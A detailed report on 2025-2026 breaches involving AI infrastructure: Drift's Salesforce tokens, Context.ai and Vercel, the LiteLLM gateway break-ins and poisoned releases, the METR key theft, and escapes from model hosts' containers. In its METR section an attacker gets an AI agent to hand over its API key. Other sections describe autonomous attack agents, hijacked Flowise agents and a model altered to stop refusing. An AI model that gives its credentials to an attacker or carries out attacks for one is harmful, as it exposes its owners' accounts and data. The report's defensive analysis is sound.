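Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which ended the thefts. They told Cloudflare, which had noticed nothing wrong, on 23 August, six days after its data was stolen. The thieves still had the credentials in the text they had taken. Customers sometimes paste keys into support cases, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen cases, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It has seen no suspicious activity involving those tokens.

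Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, also learned of the problem on 23 August and told customers to replace any credentials they had shared in support cases. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the stolen data contained victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). Working keys accumulate in support cases, as they do in Cursor's agent traces, without anyone intending to store them there.

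There is little public evidence that the attacker got further with these keys. In late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use them in its current investigations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. But on 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, which turned out to be invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's data. If so, the attacker was already trying to use one victim's data to reach another a day after the first known thefts.

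#### How many organisations

The usual count of organisations affected by the Drift breach comes from Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, who told CyberScoop about "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts have tended to drop the word "potentially". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and by early September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Many victims would have had no reason to announce it, so 22 is surely too low. The 700 is best read as the number of organisations exposed, and Google has not said how many of them lost data.

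Google gave that estimate while Salesloft still believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August Google reported the mailbox thefts and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised, but it kept the estimate at 700. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected a program with an API key had to revoke the key themselves.

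Companies with fewer connections were less exposed. *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025), from the security company Sophos, reports that Sophos used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, and that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Just ceasing to be a customer may not be enough. Mandiant identified one victim that might have been a former Drift customer, though it was still checking when CyberScoop reported this.

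A group on Telegram repeatedly claimed responsibility for the attack but offered no proof. Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was no compelling evidence linking the attack to any known group.

### Context.ai: one employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, which required OAuth tokens.

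Trend Micro traces the breach to around February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions the infection. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) begins in March, when the company found an intruder in its AWS account. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It did not learn until April, partly through information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. One of the tokens belonged to a Vercel employee.

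Vercel provides tools for building web applications and runs the finished applications on its own cloud, as SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) explains. Vercel (2026) describes what happened there:

1. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account led to the employee's account at Vercel.
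3. From there the attacker entered one of Vercel's internal environments and moved through its systems.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables belonging to customers.

Vercel calls the variables that the attacker read "non-sensitive", which could be misleading. The label means only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading its value back. The unmarked variables could still contain API keys, database passwords and signing keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any stored this way. An AI application hosted on Vercel might well keep its model provider's key in such a variable.

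Vercel has not published how many customers were affected. It first found a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this attack. With outside help, it confirmed that the attacker had not altered the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

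#### Where the two companies' accounts differ

| | Context.ai | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee signed up with a work account | An employee used a third-party AI tool |
| How the attacker got in | Used a stolen OAuth token to access Vercel's Google Workspace | Took over the employee's Google Workspace account |
| The permissions | The employee granted "Allow All", and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted it | Not mentioned |
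| Context.ai users at risk | "Some" consumer users | Potentially hundreds, across many organisations |

The most technically interesting difference is over how the attacker got in. An OAuth token permits only what its scopes list, whereas taking over an account usually means being able to log in as its owner. Neither company explains how the attacker got from the token to control of the Google account, or from there into an account at Vercel. If the token gave access to the employee's email, a password reset or an emailed login link could have been enough. Vercel may also have been using "take over" loosely.

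Each company leaves out the part that reflects badly on itself. Context.ai points to Vercel's settings but doesn't explain why its own investigation in March missed the tokens. Vercel doesn't discuss the permissions its employee granted or whether its administrators could have blocked them. Google lets Workspace administrators restrict which apps employees may connect, so Context.ai's criticism seems fair. But Context.ai could have had every user's token cancelled in March as a precaution. Shutting down its servers would not have cancelled them, because Google issued the tokens and decides whether to accept them. Cancelling them in March might have protected Vercel, depending on when the attacker used the employee's token, but neither company has published that date.

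### Approved and unapproved apps

Companies bought Drift as an ordinary business product, and someone with authority over each company's Salesforce account connected it. Context.ai had no contract with Vercel, and Vercel's security staff may not have known that anyone there used it.

Drift's customers had approved it as a supplier and still lost data. In one respect, approval made things worse, because Drift's connection served the whole company. At Cloudflare, its token could read support cases from all of Cloudflare's customers. Context.ai's token came from one employee, and the attacker had to get through several more systems before reaching customers' secrets.

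Approval helped most after the tokens were stolen. Salesloft and Salesforce knew which companies had connected Drift, so they could notify those companies, though rather late. Cloudflare and Workday then knew which connection to cut. Context.ai, by contrast, learned about the stolen tokens with help from a victim that wasn't its customer. An approved supplier can also tell its customers which network addresses it will connect from, and one of Drift's customers had made good use of this.

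### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

Okta, which makes login software for businesses, had connected Drift to its Salesforce account. When the thefts became public, Okta searched its logs and found that someone had tried and failed to access the account with a stolen Drift token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes the failure to a list Okta had given Salesforce of the network addresses from which Salesforce should accept connections. The token was genuine, but the request came from an address that was not on the list, so Salesforce refused it.

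This kind of list works well for software. Employees may connect from many places, but Drift's servers used a fixed set of addresses, which Drift had published before the attack. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the app's vendor must declare its addresses, and the service that holds the data must be able to restrict API access to them. Salesforce can do this, but many other services can't, so Okta is unable to protect all its connections this way.

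Okta calls the work on Salesforce a "significant effort" but doesn't say what it cost. Much of the effort probably went into protecting employees' logins. Employees all had to connect through a company VPN, which routes their traffic through a few known addresses, so that the list could cover them as well as software. Restricting software, which stopped the Drift token, was simpler, and Okta says it "shouldn't be as hard as it sounds". A company that couldn't afford a VPN for all its staff could still restrict its connected apps, but someone would have to update the list whenever a vendor moved to new addresses, or the vendor's app would stop working.

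Okta sells security products and so has an interest in promoting this explanation, but it fits what other companies found. Salesloft told customers to treat any Drift connection from an address outside its published list as suspect. The attacker at Cloudflare used two addresses outside that list, both of which Salesloft identified as malicious. The same address restriction would probably have stopped that theft too. Okta reports that its controls also held from October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce.

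The attacker had already been inside Drift's AWS account, and might have got past the restriction by sending the requests from Drift's own servers, since Salesforce would have seen an approved address. But they would have had to stay in an account where Salesloft might have noticed them, whereas without the restriction a copied token works from anywhere. Okta claims only that such controls make attacks harder and give defenders time. Like Lodderstedt and colleagues, it also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the app, so that a copied token is useless without the key. This would not stop a thief who could also use the app's key.

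## LiteLLM: attacks on the gateway that holds the model keys

Drift and Context.ai held tokens for other organisations and their employees. A company that runs an AI gateway can build up a similar collection of its own credentials. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for the cloud security company Wiz, calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway. Users can run it on their own servers. In 2026 attackers broke into LiteLLM gateways that companies had left open to the internet. In March and again in October, attackers also got malware into LiteLLM's official releases, so users installed it themselves.

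### What the gateway does with a request

In the furniture shop's chain, the chatbot server sent every question through a gateway. With LiteLLM, that step works roughly like this:

1. The gateway checks the caller's key. This is usually a virtual key, which the gateway issued and which works only there. The shop might give one to the chatbot and another to its marketing team, each with its own spending limit.
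2. The gateway chooses a provider, based on the model the caller asked for and the shop's settings.
3. It attaches the shop's real key for that provider and sends the request on.
4. It returns the answer and logs the exchange, including who asked, which model answered and what it cost. Some companies also log the full text.

This improves security because the chatbot server never receives the provider keys, and the shop can cancel one virtual key without affecting anyone else. But the gateway now holds all the provider keys in one place, along with its database password and the master key, which gives its holder administrative control of the gateway. The shop's credential graph showed one arrow leaving the gateway, but a real gateway has one for each provider and another for the database.

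Keys can also leak into logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that affected companies using a certain kind of custom request filter. The bug copied callers' API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring systems, where anyone with access could read them.

Shriki and a colleague scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key, which anyone can look up, or required no login. The share among all LiteLLM gateways is probably lower, since the scan could not reach those on private networks.

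Shriki also describes two flaws in the software itself. One was in LiteLLM's support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for AI agents to call other programs. The gateway accepted any token, even an invented one, and opened a session. The other flaw let a logged-in user run programs on the gateway's server with full administrator rights, and a default master key is enough to log in.

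### The break-in that Microsoft investigated

Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe what attackers did at one LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft, which published the investigation in August, does not name the victim. It divides the attack into stages:

1. **Entry.** The attackers probably exploited the gateway's own software over the internet. Microsoft suspects that they combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server through a feature for testing MCP connections, and the other let the attackers get past the login.
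2. **Credentials.** They read the gateway's environment variables and sent themselves the provider keys, the master key, the database password and the logins for the administration page.
3. **More software.** They downloaded further programs and disguised them as ordinary system services.
4. **Cryptomining.** They looked over the server, removed other criminals' mining software and prepared to mine cryptocurrency, which earns money from the victim's computing power.
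5. **The database.** They used the password from the second stage to log in to the gateway's database and copied its records of models and virtual keys.
6. **Persistence.** They added their own login key to a service account, set their programs to restart and made the files harder to delete.

Only the fifth stage clearly reached beyond the gateway's server. The database ran as a separate service in Microsoft's cloud, and the attackers got into it with a password from the gateway's server. Its records could include more provider keys, so the attackers had reason to copy them even after taking everything in the environment variables.

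The attackers could have used the stolen provider keys to get into the victim's accounts with the model companies. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone did, but it was watching the victim's server and might not have seen the keys used from another machine. The mining may have helped the victim notice the attack, because a server running at full power is easier to spot than a copied key.

LiteLLM had told users in an earlier notice that a flaw in the same testing feature was "not exploitable by unauthenticated users", since callers needed a valid key. That was true of the flaw by itself, but the login bypass removed the need for a key. LiteLLM says the bypass worked only in deployments that met three conditions, and it fixed the bypass in version 1.84.0.

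Microsoft also investigated attacks on two other kinds of AI software, RAGFlow and Kestra. RAGFlow answers questions from an organisation's documents. At one company using it, the attackers altered the program to send them every provider key entered from then on, so an administrator who replaced the stolen keys before cleaning the server would have exposed the new ones too. Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks. At a company using it, the attackers could read the environment variables of other programs on the same machine without a password, because Kestra had access to the system that ran them all.

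### Two poisoned releases

Keeping a gateway off the internet doesn't help if the software contains malware when the company installs it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched the user's machine for environment variables, cloud keys and database passwords, and sent what they found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

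The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM used to scan its code for flaws. LiteLLM believes that the compromise of Trivy gave them the credentials to publish LiteLLM releases. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March, five days earlier. The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a programmer who checked the code there would have found nothing wrong. Cursor's users had the same problem with the altered Claude Code extension.

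The sources disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital, which handles technology for England's health service, reported that PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed the software up to 16:00 may be affected, so it is safer to assume the longer period.

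The attack put companies at risk if they installed the latest version of LiteLLM from PyPI, but not if they ran its official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway with fixed versions of its components. Some of the companies at risk may not have known that they used LiteLLM, since other AI programs install it automatically. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although its headline presents the exposure as certain.

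#### October: a key that nobody cancelled

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, and in October an attacker got through the new one. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces how:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a settings file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed cancelling, but never cancelled it.
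2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed the token to propose changes to code, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and had the owner's full rights.
3. With that token the attacker ran automated jobs that copied out other secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers and tokens for several internal systems.
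4. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of LiteLLM, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.
5. On 21 October LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malware as version 1.107.0.

Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. That seems right, though removing it would have left another log entry that someone might have noticed.

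The more serious mistakes were leaving the May key active and giving an experimental tool the owner's token. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would have made the leaked key much less useful. Two-factor authentication on the owner's account gave no protection, as with other stolen tokens.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for nearly two hours. This time the attacker also poisoned the container images, which took almost an hour longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access. The malware attached itself to Python's startup, so it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

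*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This figure may overstate the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. But some of the thefts clearly succeeded, because within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models were accessible. Wang found that the attacker also sought model access inside LiteLLM, looking mainly for keys to model providers.

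When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the October release. The attacker is still unidentified. Researchers have linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they allege are members.

### What the decoys recorded

Few victims publish as much as LiteLLM did. Much of the other evidence about who is looking for model keys comes from honeypots, which are fake systems that researchers leave open to attack so they can record what happens. Some contain fake credentials that alert the researchers when anyone tries to use them.

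The security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, put fake AWS credentials on decoys. Over six days, apparently a single operator stole 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator asked for the cheapest model, presumably to check that a key worked without running up a noticeable bill. The operator disguised the requests to the decoys as traffic from AI companies' web crawlers. In one case the operator stole a credential with one machine and tried it from another that had never contacted the decoys, so blocking the first machine's address would not have protected the account.

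Amazon runs a much larger network of decoys called MadPot. CJ Moses of Amazon writes that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, MadPot received requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source attack tool that the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) also covers. The requests contained the agents' working memory of attacks they were carrying out. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes the aim as stealing the provider keys stored in LiteLLM and in Dify, a program for building AI applications.

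An agent usually sends its memory only to the model it runs on. Some of the attackers may therefore have been using Amazon's decoys as free models, without realising that Amazon could read everything they sent. Other decoys have attracted attackers looking for free models. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that criminals run their own attack agents through other people's exposed AI systems to attack real targets elsewhere. The security company Sekoia set up a fake server running Flowise, which connects language models to databases and other tools. One attacker stole its credentials and then tried to turn its AI agent into an assistant for attacking other organisations. The owner of a real server would have to pay for the attacker's usage, and investigators might also ask the owner about the attacks.

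Decoys are good evidence of what attackers try and how fast. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so there are few false alarms. Decoys can also support evidence from real break-ins. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP testing feature, the same feature that Microsoft suspects in its case. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that these attackers also mined cryptocurrency. Zenity saw attackers exploit a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, which gives companies some idea of how quickly they need to update.

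Researchers can learn much less about damage from decoys. The nearly 10,000 attempts Zenity recorded could have come from thousands of criminals or from a few scripts running all day. Researchers leave decoys exposed on purpose, so the results don't show how often the same attempts succeed against real gateways. The fake AWS credentials gave access to nothing valuable, so hrbrmstr could see the thief test them but not what the thief would have done with working ones. An attacker targeting a particular company may never come across a decoy.

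### LLMjacking: theft, resale and the bill

In LLMjacking, sellers of stolen access often use a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests from paying customers and forwards them to the provider with a stolen key attached. An AI gateway does much the same job for a company. The customers never see the key, and the seller can switch to another if the victim cancels it.

The security firm Sysdig described LLMjacking in May 2024. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of its reports, attackers had stolen cloud credentials through a flaw in web software and used them to reach models such as Anthropic's Claude. Sysdig later put the cost to a victim at up to $100,000 a day, though most presumably lose less. Besides the low price, some buyers of the stolen access reportedly wanted a way around sanctions.

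Even one stolen key can badly hurt a small company. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month for Google's models, until someone used their key over two days in February. One of them wrote on Reddit that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. The story rests on the developer's account, but $82,000 is plausible for a key with no spending limit.

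Sellers have to charge less than the provider, so they may earn only a small part of what the victim owes. Because this makes volume important, a gateway with keys for several providers is worth more to them than a single developer's key, and a company that holds thousands of customers' keys is worth even more. Fireworks AI attributes its early October breach to a group in this business.

#### METR: three weeks of free credits

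METR, a research non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, lost credits worth about $600,000 to an attacker. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server in Amazon's cloud and controlling them through a web page. METR (2026) calls the page "vibe-coded", meaning the researcher had an AI write it. Visitors were supposed to log in with Google, but a flaw silently turned the login off, leaving the page open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents.

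The attacker asked an agent for its API key, which makes this another case of the confused deputy problem. The attacker then installed a login key on the server so they could return later, and used the stolen API key for three weeks.

METR was slow to notice because its tests normally consume huge numbers of tokens and its staff were used to seeing odd error messages about usage limits. The model developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the $600,000 is what the credits would have cost to buy. The developer, not METR, paid for the computing, which probably cost it less than the list price.

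In May other attackers, or perhaps the same ones, targeted METR. A tip alerted METR to the group, which was apparently after money and might have wanted access to advanced models. The group tried passwords stolen elsewhere, attempted to obtain OAuth tokens, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws.

One of those systems, the website where METR publishes transcripts of its tests, had a serious bug in its database search that could have revealed unpublished transcripts. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had got in by mistake. The attackers probed the search in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it. METR had taken the search offline after the tip, but put it back a few days later without noticing the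 bug. It describes both incidents as near-misses, which is fair, since it was partly lucky in May.

### When a model key exposes data

The March thief took computing capacity, while the May attackers could have taken data. METR's own security rules show that the theft of a key can't always be classed as one or the other. METR ranks a key to public models alongside unpublished test results from those models. It ranks a key to an unreleased model, or to a model without its usual safeguards, with sensitive data, even if the key gives no access to files. A thief could buy access to a public model, but not to either of these restricted kinds.

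For most companies, it matters more what else the credential can reach.

| Stolen credential | Access to models | Access to stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual key from a gateway | Yes, within its limits | Usually none |
| Gateway master key | Yes, through every connected provider | The gateway's logs and settings |
| Provider API key | Yes | Files, batch results or saved conversations, if its scope covers them |
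| Cloud access key | If the account can use AI models | Anything else the key may read |
| Gateway database password | Only through keys stored there | Key records, settings and any logged prompts |

Someone who steals a provider key that can only send prompts can use the model at the victim's expense but can't read earlier conversations. However, many providers also store data for their customers, as Fireworks does with batch files and saved conversations. The thief can read this data too if the stolen key has access to it.

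A thief with permission to query a customised model can use it and may get it to repeat some of the private data it was trained on. Copying the weights requires permission to download them, which the provider might not offer to anyone, even the customer.

Cloud keys are the most dangerous of the everyday cases because the same key may give access to both an AI service and the company's file storage. The thieves who tested AWS credentials on AI models wanted computing power to use or sell, but a victim can't assume they stopped there. After an unexpected bill, the company needs to check everything the key could access, including services that don't appear on the bill.

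## Vertex AI, Hugging Face and Replicate: reaching other customers' model weights

Attackers usually need a stolen key or a software flaw to get into an AI gateway. Companies that host models are easier to get into, because anyone can open an account, upload a model and run it on the company's machines. If the barriers between customers are weak, the attacker can then reach other customers' weights, datasets and prompts.

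Security researchers tried to reach other customers' model weights on Google's Vertex AI, Hugging Face and Replicate, and on all three they gained more access than a customer should have. They reported the flaws, and the companies fixed them. The research on Hugging Face and Replicate dates from early 2024, and both services have changed since. But researchers found similar flaws in 2025 and 2026, though Google declined to treat one of them as a flaw. In November 2026, a real intruder replaced a model at another host.

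### Why a host runs its customers' programs

A model's weights are only numbers, so answering a question takes software that turns the question into numbers, runs them through the model and turns the result back into text or an image. Customers with unusual models write this software themselves. They also write their own training code, because each has different data. Much of Replicate's business is therefore running code that users supply, as the company's nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*.

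Some model files are programs too. Python programmers often save a model with pickle, a built-in tool that writes an object from a running program to a file. The file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and whoever writes it can add instructions unrelated to the model. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) points out that the added instructions run as soon as someone loads the file, before the software has checked its contents.

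Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models, offers a safer format called Safetensors but still accepts pickle files because so many people use them. It considered banning pickle files, but decided to scan them and put warnings on the dangerous ones. When Wiz tested the service, it would still run models that its own scanner had flagged. According to Hive Security, the scanner also missed two malicious models because they were compressed in an unexpected format. Hive Security also notes that since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default loaded only numbers and other safe types.

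A safe file format helps only when customers upload weights and nothing else. Replicate's customers upload a container, which packages the model with the software that runs it. Containers are meant to run code, so the host has to assume that some are hostile and limit what they can reach.

The first barrier is the container, which gives a program its own files and hides everyone else's. Replicate also had network rules that let a model contact only the services it needed. It also used a separate program, the director, to pass instructions to the model and communicate with the rest of Replicate on its behalf, so the model never had to hold Replicate's credentials. On a cloud platform such as Google's, isolation also depends heavily on the permissions of the service account that a customer's program runs under.

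Without such barriers, anyone who signs up can reach a host's internal network. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a test in which the security company's staff signed up for a free trial of an unnamed platform and deployed a model that ran any code they sent it. From the model's container, they could reach the platform's internal services and databases.

### Vertex AI: from one model to the rest of the project

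Vertex AI is Google's service for training and running models. A customer keeps its models and data in a project. Google does some of the work in its own projects, each dedicated to one customer project. The software there often needs the customer's data, and it gets access through a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in this arrangement. The research is fairly old, and one of its screenshots dates from December 2023.

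The first flaw concerned custom jobs, which run a customer's own code to train or adjust a model. Unit 42's researchers, who needed only permission to create custom jobs, started one containing code that let them control it from outside. The job ran under a service agent whose rights went far beyond training. The agent could read, change and delete everything in the project's storage buckets and read all the project's tables in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. If the furniture shop kept its order history in the same project, a contractor with permission to train a chatbot could have copied every order.

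The second flaw let one model give an attacker access to the others:

1. Someone at the company deploys a poisoned model, perhaps after downloading it from a public library.
2. The model starts and gives the attacker control of its container, which runs under a service account for answering requests.
3. The attacker uses that account to list the clusters, or groups of machines, that run the project's other models, and downloads those models' containers.
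4. The attacker uses the same account to copy the model files from the storage buckets where Google keeps them.

The account had read-only access, which was enough to copy every deployed model in the project. The files included adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google had disabled the export button for these models, so the attacker could download files that the owner could not export from the web page. An adapter is of little use without the model it was made for, but if that model is open, the attacker can download it too.

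Neither flaw gave access to another customer's models. Unit 42 worked in its own test project, and everything it reached belonged to that project, apart from some of Google's internal software. An outsider could still have used the second flaw against a company by getting it to deploy a poisoned model. The company could then have lost every model it kept in the same project, so testing new models in a separate project would have greatly reduced the loss.

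#### What Google fixed

Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both flaws but doesn't explain how. Later research suggests that Google blocked these particular attack routes but left broad permissions on the accounts they relied on.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) describes another way to take over the service agent for custom jobs. Vertex AI also attaches this agent to clusters that run Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine, take the agent's token, and use it to read and write the project's storage and BigQuery data. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

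Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) found much the same problem with AI agents deployed on Vertex AI. By default, their service agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting this more clearly and recommending that customers replace the default with their own service account, limited to the rights the AI agent needs. That works, but many customers will never do it because the default needs no setup.

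In *Pickle in the Middle*, Unit 42 obtained a token for an account with the same name as the one in the second ModeLeak flaw. The token still gave access to the files of other models in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of trained weights. Either the earlier fix did not cover this access or a later change restored it.

### Hugging Face and Replicate: across the boundary between customers

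Wiz changed the pickle file in a copy of GPT-2, a small open model, so that loading it would run Wiz's code. It uploaded the copy to Hugging Face as a private model and sent it a prompt. When Hugging Face loaded the file, the code gave Wiz control of a container in a cluster that also ran other customers' models.

The cluster was in Amazon's cloud, where each machine can get its own credentials from an internal service. A common default setting let the containers get them too. With those credentials, Wiz could list the other containers in the cluster and read secrets, which would have let it move further.

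Wiz's accounts differ slightly on how far its researchers got. In its report on Hugging Face, Wiz explains that an attacker could have reached other customers' models. The summary of a later Wiz talk, which covers several hosts, says the researchers "were able to achieve" access to private models, weights, datasets and prompts. The report is the better guide for Hugging Face because it sets out each step, and the last step it demonstrates is obtaining secrets. Hugging Face has confirmed the problem and says it resolved all the issues and strengthened the isolation of the environments where models run.

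Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes running a malicious model on Replicate. The model could not easily escape its container and had no useful credentials of its own, but the container shared a network with the director. This let Wiz watch the director's unencrypted traffic and insert commands into a connection that the director had already logged in to. The connection led to a queue that held requests and answers for many customers.

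Wiz tested the attack on a request from a second account of its own to avoid touching anyone else's data. It changed the request so that a server it controlled received the prompt and the answer, and showed that this server could alter the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests and queried their private models. The weights did not pass through the queue, so the attacker would have had to copy a model by imitating its answers.

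nickstenning and colleagues are candid about the cause. Replicate knew it needed to encrypt this traffic, but thought its network rules gave it more time. It had overlooked that the model and the director shared a network. After Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, Replicate took away the models' low-level network access on 2 February and had encrypted all internal traffic from model containers by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had known of the flaw or used it. The Hacker News (2024) covered the findings in May, when Wiz published them.

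#### The NVIDIA flaws

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes how Wiz later got into Replicate's queue again by a different route. The researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use the processors that run most AI models. The flaw allowed a specially made container to read the files of the machine it ran on. On Replicate's machine, they found the password to the queue, so they could log in even though the traffic was encrypted.

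They used the same flaw at Paperspace, a hosting service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean, and found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. The credentials gave access to models, source code and customers' secrets. NVIDIA and both hosts worked with Wiz on the fixes.

In July 2025 Wiz published *NVIDIAScape*, which describes a second escape through the same toolkit. Wiz warned that a malicious customer could have used it to take full control of a shared machine and copy or change the models of everyone else on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, but each host had to install the new version.

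Wiz concludes that a host should never rely on containers alone. A virtual machine is much harder to break out of because it has its own operating system core, while all the containers on a machine share the machine's. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, so a host that runs thousands of small models has a financial reason to avoid them. Wiz sells cloud security, but two container escapes through one widely used tool in about a year support its advice.

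### Replacing a model instead of copying it

With write access, an attacker can change what other customers run. Wiz got write access at Hugging Face through Spaces, where people publish small AI applications. While Hugging Face was building Wiz's application, Wiz's code could reach an internal registry of many customers' finished applications and could download or overwrite any of them. If an attacker had overwritten a customer's application, Hugging Face would have run the attacker's version. According to the summary of Wiz's talk, write access at the hosts Wiz tested would also have let an attacker put backdoors in popular models, and the backdoors would have spread to everyone who used those models.

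Unit 42 asked Google whether the service agent's broad permissions would let it alter the software that Google supplies to all Vertex AI customers. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent this.

#### Swapping a model during upload

In March 2026, however, Unit 42 reported a way to replace a Vertex AI customer's model without any access to the customer's project. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's software first put it in a storage bucket. Unless the customer had chosen a bucket, the software built the bucket's name from the project's ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first. The software checked that a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it, and so uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

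The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the file before Google collected it. In Unit 42's test, an automated program swapped it in less than 1.5 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and sent out an access token, which Unit 42 used to read the other models' files.

The attack worked only if the project did not yet have a default bucket in that region. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and a check on the bucket's owner on 15 April. Both changes are in software that customers install themselves, so a company using an old version is still exposed.

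Aviatrix lists an earlier flaw in another part of Vertex AI that also let attackers use predictable bucket names to steal or poison other customers' models. That flaw affected versions before 1.133.0, while Unit 42 found the upload flaw in 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Google had evidently fixed one feature without checking the others for the same error.

#### Prime Intellect: a real replacement

On 8 November 2026 an intruder replaced a model at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. For 53 hours, customers who asked for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash could instead get a copy altered to stop it refusing requests.

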